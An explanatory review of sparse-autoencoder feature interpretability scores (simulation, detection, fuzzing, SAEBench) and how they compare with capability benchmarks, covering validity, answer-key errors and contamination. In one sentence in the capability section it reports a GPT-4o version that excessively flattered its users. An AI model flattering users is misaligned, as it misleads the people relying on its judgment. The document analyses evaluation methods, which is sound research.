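# How far interpretability scores can be trusted as measures of feature quality, compared with capability benchmarks

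## Features, dictionaries and what a good feature would be

Interpretability research tries to work out what a neural network has learned and how it computes its outputs. With large language models, much of this work breaks the model's internal activity into parts, called features, and assigns each one a meaning. One feature might respond to text in Arabic script, another to discussions of neuroscience. A single study can produce millions of features, too many to inspect by hand, so researchers score them automatically. These scores look much like scores on a capability benchmark, which is a set of tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems. Whether feature scores deserve the same trust depends first on what a feature is and what would make one good.

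### From neurons to directions

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes each token through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model holds a list of numbers for the token, called the activation. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, 2023) studies an activation in a small model that has 512 entries, each the output of one neuron.

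Interpreting the neurons one at a time mostly fails. One neuron in that model responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server) and Korean text. In an older vision model, Inception v1, a single neuron responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and an observer learns very little from knowing that one of them is active.

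The leading explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which says that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction instead of its own neuron. A direction is a fixed pattern of weights across the whole list of numbers. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through a small case with three features and only two numbers to hold them. The three directions lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart. If one feature is present at strength 1, a readout along its own direction gives 1, and readouts along the other two give −½ each. Setting the negative values to zero then gives exactly the right answer. But if all three features are present at equal strength, the directions cancel to zero, and no method can distinguish that state from one with no features. The scheme therefore works only when features seldom occur together.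 Many features of text are rare enough for this. Arabic script, for example, made up 0.13% of the tokens in Bricken and colleagues' training data.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) showed that small artificial networks learn arrangements of this kind, but called it very unclear how much carries over to real ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), still classes superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, partly because polysemantic neurons can arise without it. Bricken and colleagues give an example in which four features never occur together, each calls for a different next token, and the network has one neuron that is either on or off. The average prediction error (measured as cross-entropy) is about 0.8 if the neuron responds to only one feature and about 0.7 if it responds to two. Training therefore favours the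 polysemantic neuron, although nothing is in superposition.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

If the hypothesis holds even roughly, each activation is a sum of a few directions out of a long list, and the task is to find the list. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small separate network that researchers train on activations collected from the model. Its encoder turns an activation $x$ into the activities $h$ of a large number of units. Its decoder then adds up one direction per unit, weighted by those activities, to give a rebuilt activation $\hat{x}$:

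$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_E x + b_E), \qquad \hat{x} = W_D h + b_D$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the weights $W$ and the offsets $b$, and the columns of $W_D$ are the units' directions. The whole set of units is a dictionary. Each unit, with its direction and the contexts in which it is active, is a learned feature; many papers say "latent". In the basic design, which Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, set out before introducing their suite of SAE scores, training minimises

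$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|h\|_1$$

The left-hand term is the squared distance between the original activation and the rebuilt one. The right-hand term is a constant $\lambda$ times the sum of the units' activities, and it penalises solutions that use many units to rebuild the activation.

Suppose an activation is (3, 4) and a dictionary has three units: A with direction (1, 0), B with (0, 1) and C with (0.6, 0.8). Let $\lambda$ be 0.1 and the offsets be zero. Activating A at 3 and B at 4 reconstructs the activation exactly, with a penalty of 0.1 × 7 = 0.7. Activating C at 5 also reconstructs it exactly, with a penalty of 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. Training therefore favours an encoder that activates only C. An encoder can do this if its weights for C are (0.6, 0.8), which give 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5, and its weights for A and B give negative sums on this input, which ReLU turns into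 zeros.

Lowering C from 5 to 4.95 reduces the loss slightly further, to 0.4975, because the squared error rises to only 0.0025 while the penalty drops to 0.495. So the penalty pulls activities a little below their correct values, a fault that Barez and colleagues call shrinkage. Some newer designs avoid it by dropping the penalty and keeping only the $k$ most active units for each token.

Real dictionaries can have millions of units. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three dictionaries on Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial Anthropic model, with roughly 1, 4 and 34 million units. In each, fewer than 300 units were active on an average token, and the rebuilt activations explained at least 65% of the variance of the originals. About 65% of the units in the largest dictionary were dead, meaning they were never active in a sample of ten million tokens.

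The loss does not measure whether a person can understand a unit. Karvonen and colleagues give the extreme case of a dictionary of unlimited size, which could achieve ideal reconstruction and sparsity by using one active unit for each activation. It would amount to a lookup table and give no insight into the model. In practice, a low loss tends to come with units that people can understand, so Templeton and colleagues used it to tune their training, though they describe it as "only a proxy" for what they wanted.

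Bricken and colleagues tried judging dictionaries with an information measure, on the idea that the best dictionary gives the shortest total description of the dictionary and the data. The measure did not generally track how interpretable the features seemed to them, so they instead relied on reading features by eye, counting how often units were active, checking the reconstruction error, and testing on toy models where they knew the answer. Anyone who wants to know whether a dictionary is good has to measure that separately, after training.

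### Learned features and true features

Interpretability scores for an ordinary language model can't be checked against a list of its true features, the variables that the model itself represents and uses, because no such list exists. Researchers have these lists only for synthetic data and a few specially built cases. The gap is easy to miss because papers use the word "feature" loosely. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) identifies four things that papers call a "feature": single neurons, directions, dictionary elements and parts of circuits.

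The toy dictionary shows why a learned feature need not be a true one. One variable at strength 5 and two variables at strengths 3 and 4 explain the activation (3, 4) equally well. The sparsity penalty selects the single variable, even if the model combined two. Mathematical results guarantee recovery of the original directions when they overlap little, but Barez and colleagues think heavy overlap is probably unavoidable in large language models. They also report that retraining an SAE on the same data from a different random start often reproduces fewer than half of the features.

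Even a feature that looks right can unexpectedly fail to activate on some inputs it should cover. A unit for "words starting with S" may not activate on the word "short", because a more specific unit for "short" already includes part of its direction. Barez and colleagues advise treating a dictionary as one workable approximation among several.

Some learned features still hold up well when tested. Bricken and colleagues found one for Arabic script. Arabic script made up 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active, and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. Setting the feature to zero made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. An SAE trained on a second model, which differed from the first only in its random initialisation, contained a very similar feature, and the activity of the two correlated at 0.91. The feature misses some cases, such as some instances of the prefix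 "al-", where another unit is active instead. This is close to the best evidence anyone has for a single learned feature, and it was available because a program can recognise Arabic characters. Bricken and colleagues note that no such simple check exists for a feature about fantasy games.

### Four meanings of "good"

People who call a feature good may mean that they can understand it, that its description is accurate, that it matches a variable the model uses, or that it helps with some task. A feature can be good in one of these senses but not in another. A hypothetical example is the "recipe feature", a unit whose twenty most strongly activating passages all come from bread recipes.

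The recipe feature is easy to understand because anyone shown those twenty passages sees at once what they have in common. But how easy a feature is to understand depends on people as well as on the model. Barez and colleagues allow that a network may consistently use concepts that have no natural description in words. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun and Stolfo, 2025) examines real units that many had suspected of being junk because they are active so often. Some turned out to track position in the text, and others to regulate how spread out the model's predictions are. When Sun and Stolfo removed the directions these units cover from the activations and retrained the SAE, few new units of this kind appeared, which suggests that the units reflect something in the model. A reader given twenty sample passages would probably have given up on explaining them.

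Suppose someone writes "bread recipes" as the recipe feature's explanation, the short text said to describe when a feature is active. In a larger sample, 1,000 passages activate the unit, but only 300 are bread recipes. The rest are cocktail recipes, paint-mixing instructions and laboratory protocols, so the explanation is clear but wrong. Changing it to "measured quantities in instructions" would make it accurate without changing the unit. Accuracy therefore depends on both the unit and the text. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) defines the problem as scoring how faithfully a given text describes a given neuron on a given dataset, and reports that researchers have not agreed on which score to use. Automated interpretability scores, in which one language model writes the explanation and another uses it to predict the unit's activity, mostly measure this kind of accuracy.

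Suppose a researcher then sets the recipe feature to zero while the model reads recipes, and the predictions do not change. The feature tracks a real pattern in the text, but the model seems not to use it, or has the same information elsewhere. An SAE is trained only on activations, so it can in principle pick up structure in the training text that does not affect what the model does. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on six levels. The lowest is that the activation carries some statistical information about the feature, and the highest is an account that predicts behaviour it was not fitted to. A good description of when a feature activates ranks low on this scale, and a claim that the model uses the feature requires an intervention.

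Real features show the same split. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, gave features of Google's Gemma 2 models two scores. The input score is the share of a feature's most activating tokens that are also among the tokens its direction points to in the model's vocabulary. The output score measures how much amplifying the feature raises the model's probability of producing the tokens its direction points to. A feature for the word "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005, and amplifying it strongly made the model repeat the word "school". A feature for "hair" had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and amplifying it moderately produced a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair. Features rarely scored high on both.

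A feature's usefulness depends on the task. The recipe feature could serve as a detector for filtering recipes and laboratory protocols out of a dataset, whether or not the model uses it. But steering with it, which means adding the feature's direction to the activation while the model runs, would probably not make the model write more precise instructions. Developers want features for such work. For example, *Qwen-Scope* (2026) presents SAE features as development tools, with steering among the applications.

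### Proxy, reliability, validity, null control

Researchers have no list of true features, so they score real dictionaries by proxy, using a quantity they can measure in place of the one that matters. Two such proxies are reconstruction error and how accurately a judge can tell where the recipe feature is active. The judge is the person or language model whose answers produce the score.

A score is reliable if it stays the same when the thing it measures has not changed. If the recipe feature gets 0.9 today and 0.7 tomorrow because the test drew different passages, the score is unreliable.

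A score is valid if it measures what its users say it measures. The idea comes from psychology. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that researchers in that field study abstract things like personality traits with noisy and underspecified instruments. A score can be perfectly reliable without being valid. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes that a benchmark can return the same result every time while leaving out much of what it is supposed to cover. For example, a test using only the recipe feature's top twenty passages would give the label "bread recipes" full marks on every run.

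A null control repeats the test after removing the supposed cause of a high score. The tester might shuffle the explanations so that each feature is paired with another feature's text, or swap the trained units for random ones. If the recipe feature scores 0.9 with its own explanation and 0.85 with another feature's, most of its score does not depend on having the right explanation. Barez and colleagues call for a similar control in causal tests, where removing a feature should do more damage than removing random components of the same size. They object that many methods are said to improve interpretability without an adequate comparison of this kind.

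## Why a feature score is less certain than a capability score

How far to trust a test score depends on whether there is an answer key, what score guessing would earn, what a perfect score would mean, how independent the scorer is, and how closely the test resembles what its users want. A geometry question and the recipe feature differ on all five, so a model that gets 90% on a mathematics test and a feature that gets 0.9 on an interpretability test may not have done equally well.

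### A triangle and a recipe feature

Triangle ABC has an interior angle of 93° at A and an exterior angle of 130° at B. What is the interior angle at C? An exterior angle equals the sum of the interior angles at the other two corners, so the angle at C is 130 − 93 = 37 degrees. For the recipe feature, the more accurate explanation is "measured quantities in instructions".

Anyone who knows the geometry can work out that the answer is 37 without consulting the model or the people who set the test. A judge's prediction that a passage about mixing paint will activate the recipe feature can also be checked, because the SAE records exactly how active the feature is on every token. But researchers usually want to know whether the model itself has a variable for measured quantities, and nobody can look that up.

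Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes how its interpretability team chose among many possible scores. The team plotted each score against training loss for dictionaries of different sizes and training lengths. It kept three that improved as the loss fell, because earlier experiments had convinced it that a lower loss meant better features. This is reasonable when there are no known correct answers to check against, but the loss is itself a proxy for feature quality. A score that correctly penalised a fault the loss ignores would have looked unreliable, and the team might have dropped it.

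A blind guess on the triangle question, at a whole number of degrees between 1 and 179, has a 1 in 179 chance of being right, or 1 in 4 if the test offers four options. One of Anthropic's feature tests gives the judge two similar sentences and asks which of them activates the feature, so random guessing scores 50% on average. A judge can beat 50% without learning much about the feature, for example by relying on the digits in passages that activate the recipe feature. The score of a null control is therefore a more informative baseline than chance, but researchers have to measure it afresh for each test.

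A perfect score on a valid geometry test means that the model solved every problem. A perfect score for the recipe feature means only that the judge predicted correctly on every passage in the test. Even a wrong label can achieve that if the passages are too alike. A true feature can also score badly if a judge can't predict it from a short description, as may be true of Sun and Stolfo's position-tracking units. Nobody knows what the best possible dictionary for a real model would score, so a score of 0.8 could be close to the limit or far below it.

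A simple program can compare a model's answer with 37. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that 81.3% used exact matching for at least part of their scoring, while 17.1% used a language model as a judge. A judge that has the correct answer often needs only to decide whether the model's answer matches it. The judge of a feature has the harder task of working out what the feature responds to and applying that to new text. A better judge could therefore raise the recipe feature's score with no change in the feature. Anthropic ran all its tests with one judge, Claude 3 Haiku, so the results depend partly on what that model could work out.

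Finally, capability benchmarks test work that users want done, such as calculating an angle. Test makers can also move towards harder and more realistic tasks. For example, the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) includes in its index of model capabilities 132 coding tasks from real open-source projects, where a solution counts as good if a project's maintainer would accept it.

People usually want features so that they can find a dangerous tendency in a model or correct a fault, but there are few such successes to compare feature scores with. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) credits the field with real improvements to models, such as better architectures inspired by the discovery of attention heads that continue repeated patterns, but cites no success story in safety. When a version of GPT-4o began flattering its users excessively, people noticed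 from its behaviour, and as far as the public knows, no analysis of the model's internals helped to diagnose or fix the problem. Potts is optimistic about the long term but would rely on adversarial testing of behaviour to judge a model's near-term risks.

### How far each score is from real use

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) sorts interpretability evaluations into three levels according to who takes part and how realistic the task is. Common feature scores fit these levels as follows.

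| Level | What the evaluation involves | Feature scores at this level |
|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | People do a real task with the help of explanations | Whether auditors find more faults in a model when they can consult its features |
| Human-grounded | People do a simplified task | Whether people can pick out the passage that does not activate a feature |
| Functionally grounded | A formal measure stands in for people | Reconstruction error, sparsity, and any score from a language-model judge |

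Picking out the item that does not belong is an old test from research on topic models, which group words into themes. Doshi-Velez and Kim list it among the simplified tasks for people. When a language model replaces the person, the test becomes a formal proxy, even if the wording is the same.

Doshi-Velez and Kim think proxies suit immature methods or cases where experiments on people would be unethical, but are most appropriate after someone has validated them, for instance with people. An automated feature score therefore needs evidence that the judge's answers match people's, and that people who do well on the simplified task do better on a real one. Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed collecting the second kind of evidence in a large grid of real tasks and interpretability methods, with the measured performance in each cell. They admitted that this would be expensive, because every cell needs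 an experiment in a real application. Four years later, *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) reported that language model researchers rarely ran such experiments.

A capability benchmark also simplifies real work, but the model under test does the task itself, so its score is a small sample of the ability that users care about. The score on a feature test instead samples the judge's ability to make sense of the feature, because the judge does the task and the feature only supplies the material.

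### What goes wrong with capability benchmarks

None of this makes capability scores clean. The simplest problem is sampling error, since any test contains only some of the questions it could have asked. If a model gets a share $p$ of $n$ questions right, the standard error is roughly

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

and the score on a fresh set of similar questions would usually lie within about two or three standard errors of the old one. For 68% on 1,000 questions, the standard error is 1.5 percentage points. For 72% on 40 questions it is about 7 points. Artificial Analysis uses a 40-question physics test on which GPT-6 Astra scored 72% and GPT-6.1 Sol 69%, and a gap that small is weak evidence about which model would do better on new questions. The calculation is easy, yet only 16.0% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed came with uncertainty estimates or statistical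 tests.

Answer keys contain mistakes too. One question in a set of simple word problems describes 14 bags of cookies and asks how many bags there are, but the answer in the key is 2. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) looked for such errors in fifteen older benchmarks by giving each question to several leading models and inspecting by hand every question that at least one model got "wrong". In reading comprehension, as many as 30% of the questions had problems. In GSM8K, a popular set of school maths problems, faulty questions outnumbered leading models' errors, so the last few points of the score carried very little information. After Vendrow and colleagues corrected or removed the faulty questions, the models of January 2025 still made real mistakes on most of the benchmarks.

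Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, automated the search using a statistical model from educational testing. It gives the probability that model $m$ agrees with the key on question $i$ as

$$P = c_i + (d_i - c_i)\,\sigma\big(a_i(\theta_m - b_i)\big)$$

Here $\theta_m$ is the model's ability, $b_i$ is the question's difficulty and $a_i$ sets how sharply agreement with the answer key depends on ability. The function $\sigma$ rises from 0 to 1, so very weak models agree with the key at rate $c_i$ and very strong ones at rate $d_i$. On a four-option question with a correct key, agreement might rise from 0.25 to 1 as models improve. If the key is wrong, agreement falls towards 0, because stronger models choose the correct answer more often. Land and Bikel fitted the curve to each question twice, with $d_i = 1$ and then $d_i = 0$, and flagged the question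 if the second fit was better.

Land and Bikel did this with the answers of 114 models to questions from seven benchmarks. Of the 874 questions they flagged, 81% had a wrong key or no single best answer, compared with 3% of the rest. Those rates are approximate because they relied on a language model, GPT-5.4, to decide which keys were wrong. The triangle question is one of their examples of a bad label. The question itself is fine, but the benchmark RM-Bench had turned it into a choice between two written answers, and the key marks a concise paragraph as better than numbered steps.

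Wrong answer keys can also expose contamination, which happens when test material gets into a model's training data. One model trained to rate other models' answers agreed with the wrong keys 78% of the time, while its peers averaged 38%. Land and Bikel could not tell from its answers whether it had been trained on the benchmark data or its developers had tuned it too closely to the benchmark. Private tests are the usual defence, and 60% of Artificial Analysis's index now relies on private questions or answers.

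Benchmarks also become less useful as models improve. Vendrow and colleagues describe a life cycle in which the best models start below 50%, climb to about 90–95% and stop improving, after which researchers move on. In a September update, Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, because it had reached this stage. The 40-question physics test was left from a set of 70 questions after the firm removed 30 that seven leading models had solved on every attempt.

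The most serious fault of capability benchmarks is weak validity. A test of "reasoning" needs a definition of reasoning, and Bean and colleagues judged that 47.8% of the definitions in the benchmarks they reviewed were contested. Only 53.4% of the benchmark papers gave any evidence that the test measured what it was supposed to measure. The review mentions an American mathematics contest that bans calculators, so its problems use numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A good score therefore does not predict how well a model will handle harder arithmetic.

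### Humanity's Last Exam

The benchmark Humanity's Last Exam has nearly all of these faults. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) says that the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI built it because leading models had passed 90% on popular tests. Experts in many disciplines wrote the questions. In early 2025, OpenAI's o1 had the best score on the full set, 8.0%, according to *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). In November 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools.

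Scores started low partly because the organisers kept only questions that the leading models of the time had failed. They also told reviewers to spend no more than five minutes checking a solution. When experts later rechecked a sample, they disagreed with the answer key on an estimated 15.4% of questions, and on about 18% in biology, chemistry and health. If the key were wrong on all the disputed questions, a flawless model would score about 85%, so 74.2% would be closer to the highest achievable score than it looks.

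*HLE-Verified* (2026) sorts the exam's faults into errors in the question, the answer and the worked solution. Some questions omit a necessary condition, and some answers cover only part of the question. The makers have since published HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions, half on reasoning and half on knowledge. Artificial Analysis measured 68% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 64% for GPT-6 Astra. Both scored 78% on reasoning, so the gap came entirely from knowledge, where Claude scored 58% and GPT-6 Astra scored 50%.

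A rise from 8% to 74.2% is far too large for sampling error to explain, and wrong answer keys mostly lower scores. Access to tools raised the score by an unknown amount, and leaked answers may have too, but leading models also do well on difficult private tests. The progress is real, though the exact percentage is less certain. Phan and colleagues wrote at the outset that a high score would show expert performance on closed questions with checkable answers, but would not by itself show that a model can do research independently.

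### Degree or kind?

One could argue that capability scores and feature scores differ only in how uncertain they are, and the best evidence for this comes from the hardest capability tests. The evaluation nonprofit METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the horizon of public models at up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers, doubling about every 3.6 months. They also report that capabilities are becoming harder to measure. One practical difficulty is that timing a skilled person on a 27-hour task takes more than three working days for a single data point.

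Other tasks have no checkable answer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes one in which models designed new AI evaluations and METR researchers scored the designs. The researchers considered none of them useful. These scores depended on expert opinion rather than an answer key, so a different panel might have rated the designs higher. As models take on more work like this, capability scores lose some of the advantages of the triangle question.

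Most of the faults on the list are matters of degree. Feature tests have sampling error too, some capability tests rely on language-model judges, and both kinds of test can be far removed from real use. But the argument from degree leaves out a distinction that Doshi-Velez and Kim draw between uncertainty that can be calculated, such as the error in an estimate of a missile's position, and what they call incompleteness. A problem is incomplete when it is not fully defined, and the resulting bias has no known size. Because other experts can work out the answers to Humanity's Last Exam for themselves, researchers could estimate that 15.4% of its answer keys are disputed. Nobody can recheck a sample of true features in that way, outside synthetic data and a few specially built cases.

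A test of "reasoning" is incomplete in the same sense. If critics reject the word, though, its makers can still make the narrower claim that the model solves problems like these, which is often all that a user needs. The corresponding claim for the recipe feature is that a judge can tell when the unit is active. That may well be true, and it is enough for someone who wants a detector. But it doesn't explain how the model handles recipes, so the difference between the two cases seems to be one of kind rather than degree.

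A feature score is also less certain because it partly measures the SAE that produced the feature. A learned feature exists only because somebody trained an SAE, and it may not reappear when they train another. A capability benchmark, by contrast, scores a language model that exists independently of the test.

### Borrowing an answer key from experts

Researchers have tried to fill the gap with explanations that human experts have already published. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) tested this on circuits, which are groups of model components that carry out a task together. Most of the components were attention heads, which move information between tokens. In one task, a model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and has to continue with "Mary". An agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 experimented on each component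 and described its role. GPT-5, acting as a judge, then matched the description to one in the original study. Across six such tasks, the agent looked competitive with the human researchers.

The answer key proved unreliable. One study had labeled a head "previous-token", meaning that it attends to the token just before the current one. The agent's experiments did not consistently show this, so Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 ordinary pieces of text. The previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases, so an agent would have lost marks for describing the head more accurately than the experts had.

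Memorization was another problem. Claude could list the heads in the Mary-and-John circuit and their roles without running any experiments, and GPT-5 also showed signs of having memorized the published result. In less famous cases, Claude could often guess a plausible mechanism from the task alone. To test the agent's reliance on evidence, Haklay and colleagues mixed its experimental results with randomly shuffled ones. Accuracy dropped substantially once the shuffled share exceeded 70%, so memorization can't explain everything. Below that level, accuracy barely changed, which could mean either that the agent had memorized the answer or that the remaining real results still showed the pattern.

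Grading against a key of final answers also gives no credit for a better investigation. A simpler system that received a fixed set of results and ran no experiments of its own did about as well as the agent.

Haklay and colleagues then tried a test that needs no expert answer key. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's predictions. They swapped every pair of heads and scored each grouping by whether heads were more interchangeable with members of their own group than with other heads. On five tasks, the experts' groupings scored between 0.02 and 0.21, and random groupings between −0.28 and −0.18. The experts had evidently found something real, even where individual labels were wrong. The agent's groupings averaged between −0.13 and 0.07. In four of the five tasks, groupings with better swap scores also tended to agree more with the experts'.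 The swap test can support a claim that certain heads belong together, but a group can pass it even if its description is completely wrong.

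## How context identification scores are computed

"Context identification" is a descriptive label, rarely used in papers, for a family of tests in which a judge either says which contexts activate a feature or picks the context that does not belong. The individual tests are called simulation, detection, fuzzing, purity, contrastive evaluation, sort evaluation, and intruder detection.

To compute most context identification scores, the tester first runs the language model and its SAE over a large body of text and records how active each feature is on every token. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) used ten million tokens. A language model called the explainer then reads passages that activate a feature (40 passages of 32 tokens each in that paper) and writes a short explanation. The judge receives the explanation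 and some new passages, and the tester compares its answers with the recorded activations. The contrastive, sort and intruder tests skip the explanation and give the judge example passages instead.

### Simulation

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI introduced simulation in 2023 to score GPT-4's explanations of single neurons in GPT-2. The judge reads an explanation and a passage and predicts how active the feature is on each token. The prompt in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) has a blank after every token, which the judge fills with a whole number from 0 to 10. The prompt includes a practice case about a feature for vowels, where the right answers for the letters a to f are 10 for a and e and 0 for the rest.

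The score is the Pearson correlation between predicted and recorded activity. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, gives the formula that OpenAI's code uses, which pools the tokens of all the passages:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i - \bar{a})(\hat{a}_i - \bar{\hat{a}})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i - \bar{a})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (\hat{a}_i - \bar{\hat{a}})^2}}$$

Here $a_i$ is the recorded activity on token $i$, $\hat{a}_i$ is the prediction, and the bars mark averages over all tokens. The score is 1 for perfect predictions and averages 0 for predictions unrelated to the feature.

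Suppose the recipe feature's activity on the five tokens of "Add 200 grams of flour" is 0, 9, 6, 0, 0. The judge predicts 0, 10, 5, 0, 5, which is wrong about "flour" being active. The correlation is 60/√(72 × 70), or about 0.85. Doubling every prediction would not change it, because correlation depends on the pattern of the predictions and not on their scale.

Pooling the passages gives a judge credit for recognising the right passage, even if it does not identify which words matter. If we add another five-token passage that does not activate the feature, a cruder judge that predicts 5 for every token of the recipe and 0 for every token of the other passage scores 0.49.

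Testers usually run simulations on a "top-and-random" mix of passages, some that activate the feature most strongly and some chosen at random. Random passages alone would seldom contain any activity to predict, and scoring hundreds of them for each feature would take a lot of compute. Paulo and colleagues object that this mix has the wrong emphasis. They argue that because a typical SAE feature is inactive on almost all text, most of what there is to know about it is whether it is active, so an explanation should be good at ruling passages out.

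### Detection and fuzzing

Paulo and colleagues treat an explanation as a classifier that separates active passages from inactive ones. In detection, the judge receives the explanation and five shuffled passages, and outputs 1 or 0 for each passage depending on whether the feature should be active anywhere in it. The judge does not have to identify the token on which the feature is active.

In fuzzing, each passage has some tokens between double angle brackets, and the judge answers 1 only if every marked token fits the explanation. For the recipe feature, "Add <<200 grams>> of flour" would be correct and "<<Add>> 200 grams of <<flour>>" would not.

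The judge sees solved examples before the real questions, and these can be odd. One detection example uses an explanation about positions in American football, specifically the tight end. The sample answer marks a passage about a tackle and a guard as active but one about a defensive end as inactive, and it is hard to see what rule a judge could learn from this.

Testers often summarise the answers as balanced accuracy, which gives active and inactive passages equal weight however many there are of each:

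$$\mathrm{BA} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{active passages accepted}}{\text{all active passages}} + \frac{\text{inactive passages rejected}}{\text{all inactive passages}}\right)$$

Fuzzing uses correctly marked passages in place of active ones and wrongly marked passages in place of inactive ones. Guessing gives 0.5 on average. Some papers instead report an AUC, the probability that the judge rates a random active passage above a random inactive one, counting ties as half. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) reports the AUC for both tests. When the judge can answer only yes or no, the AUC and balanced accuracy are equal.

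The correction matters because the mixtures are often unbalanced. In 2024, the research group EleutherAI, where much of this work began, described an early version of fuzzing that used 50 correctly marked passages and 20 wrongly marked ones. A judge that accepted every passage would have had a plain accuracy of 0.714. This risk was real because EleutherAI's judges did very badly on the wrongly marked passages.

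Those 20 passages did activate the feature, but the brackets were around the wrong words. In the fuzzing runs that Chen examined on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing SAE features, the negative items are passages that do not activate the feature, so a judge can reject many of them from the topic alone. Both versions are called fuzzing, but only EleutherAI's requires the judge to know which words activate the feature.

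The same explanation can score very differently on detection and fuzzing. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature of Gemma 2 9B that is active on "is" in sentences such as "This is needed because". Its explanation, roughly "verbs that link a subject to additional information", scored 0.9 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection. With "is" in brackets, the judge could tell that the word fitted the explanation. Without brackets, the explanation was too vague for the judge to tell passages apart, and it did slightly worse than guessing. Another feature, which is active on web addresses that contain query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing but only 0.19 on simulation, because in simulation the judge has to decide which pieces of the address activate the feature.

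Across 800 explanations, the rank correlation with simulation scores was 0.75 for fuzzing scores and only 0.44 for detection scores. Paulo and colleagues also had people rate, from 1 to 4, how well 81 explanations fitted about 700 passages. Fuzzing scores agreed best with these ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.69, compared with 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. None of the three methods comes close to replacing the human ratings.

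The difference in price is large. Paulo and colleagues estimated what it costs to score 100,000 features on 100 passages each:

| Test | Input tokens per feature | Output tokens per feature | Cost with Llama 70B | Cost with Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 17,000 | 240 | $588 | $5,500 |
| Fuzzing | 19,600 | 249 | $676 | $6,200 |
| Simulation, all tokens at once | 104,900 | 5 | $3,600 | $31,500 |
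| Simulation, token by token | 496,900 | 46,700 | $18,700 | $219,100 |

Simulating all tokens at once requires the judge's probabilities for the words of the prompt, which the companies behind the leading closed models did not provide. Prices have changed since, but most of the cost gap comes from the difference in token counts. Paulo and colleagues add that simulation gains more from a strong judge, so the fair comparison may be between detection with Llama and simulation with Claude. Simulation with Claude costs more than 50 times as much, even if all tokens are simulated at once.

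### SAEBench's fourteen passages

The automated interpretability score in SAEBench is a form of detection. Karvonen and colleagues sample 1,000 features that aren't dead from a dictionary and record their activity on two million tokens of The Pile, a large public collection of text. The judge is GPT-4o mini. Scoring one dictionary takes about nine minutes.

*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) spells out the sampling. Every passage is a window of 21 tokens. For each feature, the tester collects 12 "top" windows around its strongest activity, 7 "importance-weighted" windows and 10 random ones. The chance of choosing an importance-weighted window is proportional to the feature's activity there, after the tester has set aside activity as strong as in the top windows. Ten top and five importance-weighted windows go to the explainer, with the active tokens marked. The remaining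 2 top and 2 importance-weighted windows join the 10 random ones in a shuffled test set of 14, without marks. The judge lists the numbers of the windows it expects to be active, and the score is plain accuracy:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\text{active windows accepted} + \text{inactive windows rejected}}{14}$$

Suppose all 10 random windows are inactive. A judge that finds 3 of the 4 active windows and wrongly accepts 1 of the 10 random ones is right on 3 + 9 = 12 of the 14 windows, an accuracy of 0.857. A judge that always answers "no" is right on 10 and gets 0.714. The table also includes other strategies that use no knowledge of the feature, with average scores where chance is involved.

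| How the judge answers | Active accepted (of 4) | Inactive rejected (of 10) | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds 3, wrongly accepts 1 | 3 | 9 | 0.857 | 0.825 |
| Always "no" | 0 | 10 | 0.714 | 0.5 |
| Picks four windows at random | 1.14 | 7.14 | 0.592 | 0.5 |
| Tosses a coin for each window | 2 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Always "yes" | 4 | 0 | 0.286 | 0.5 |

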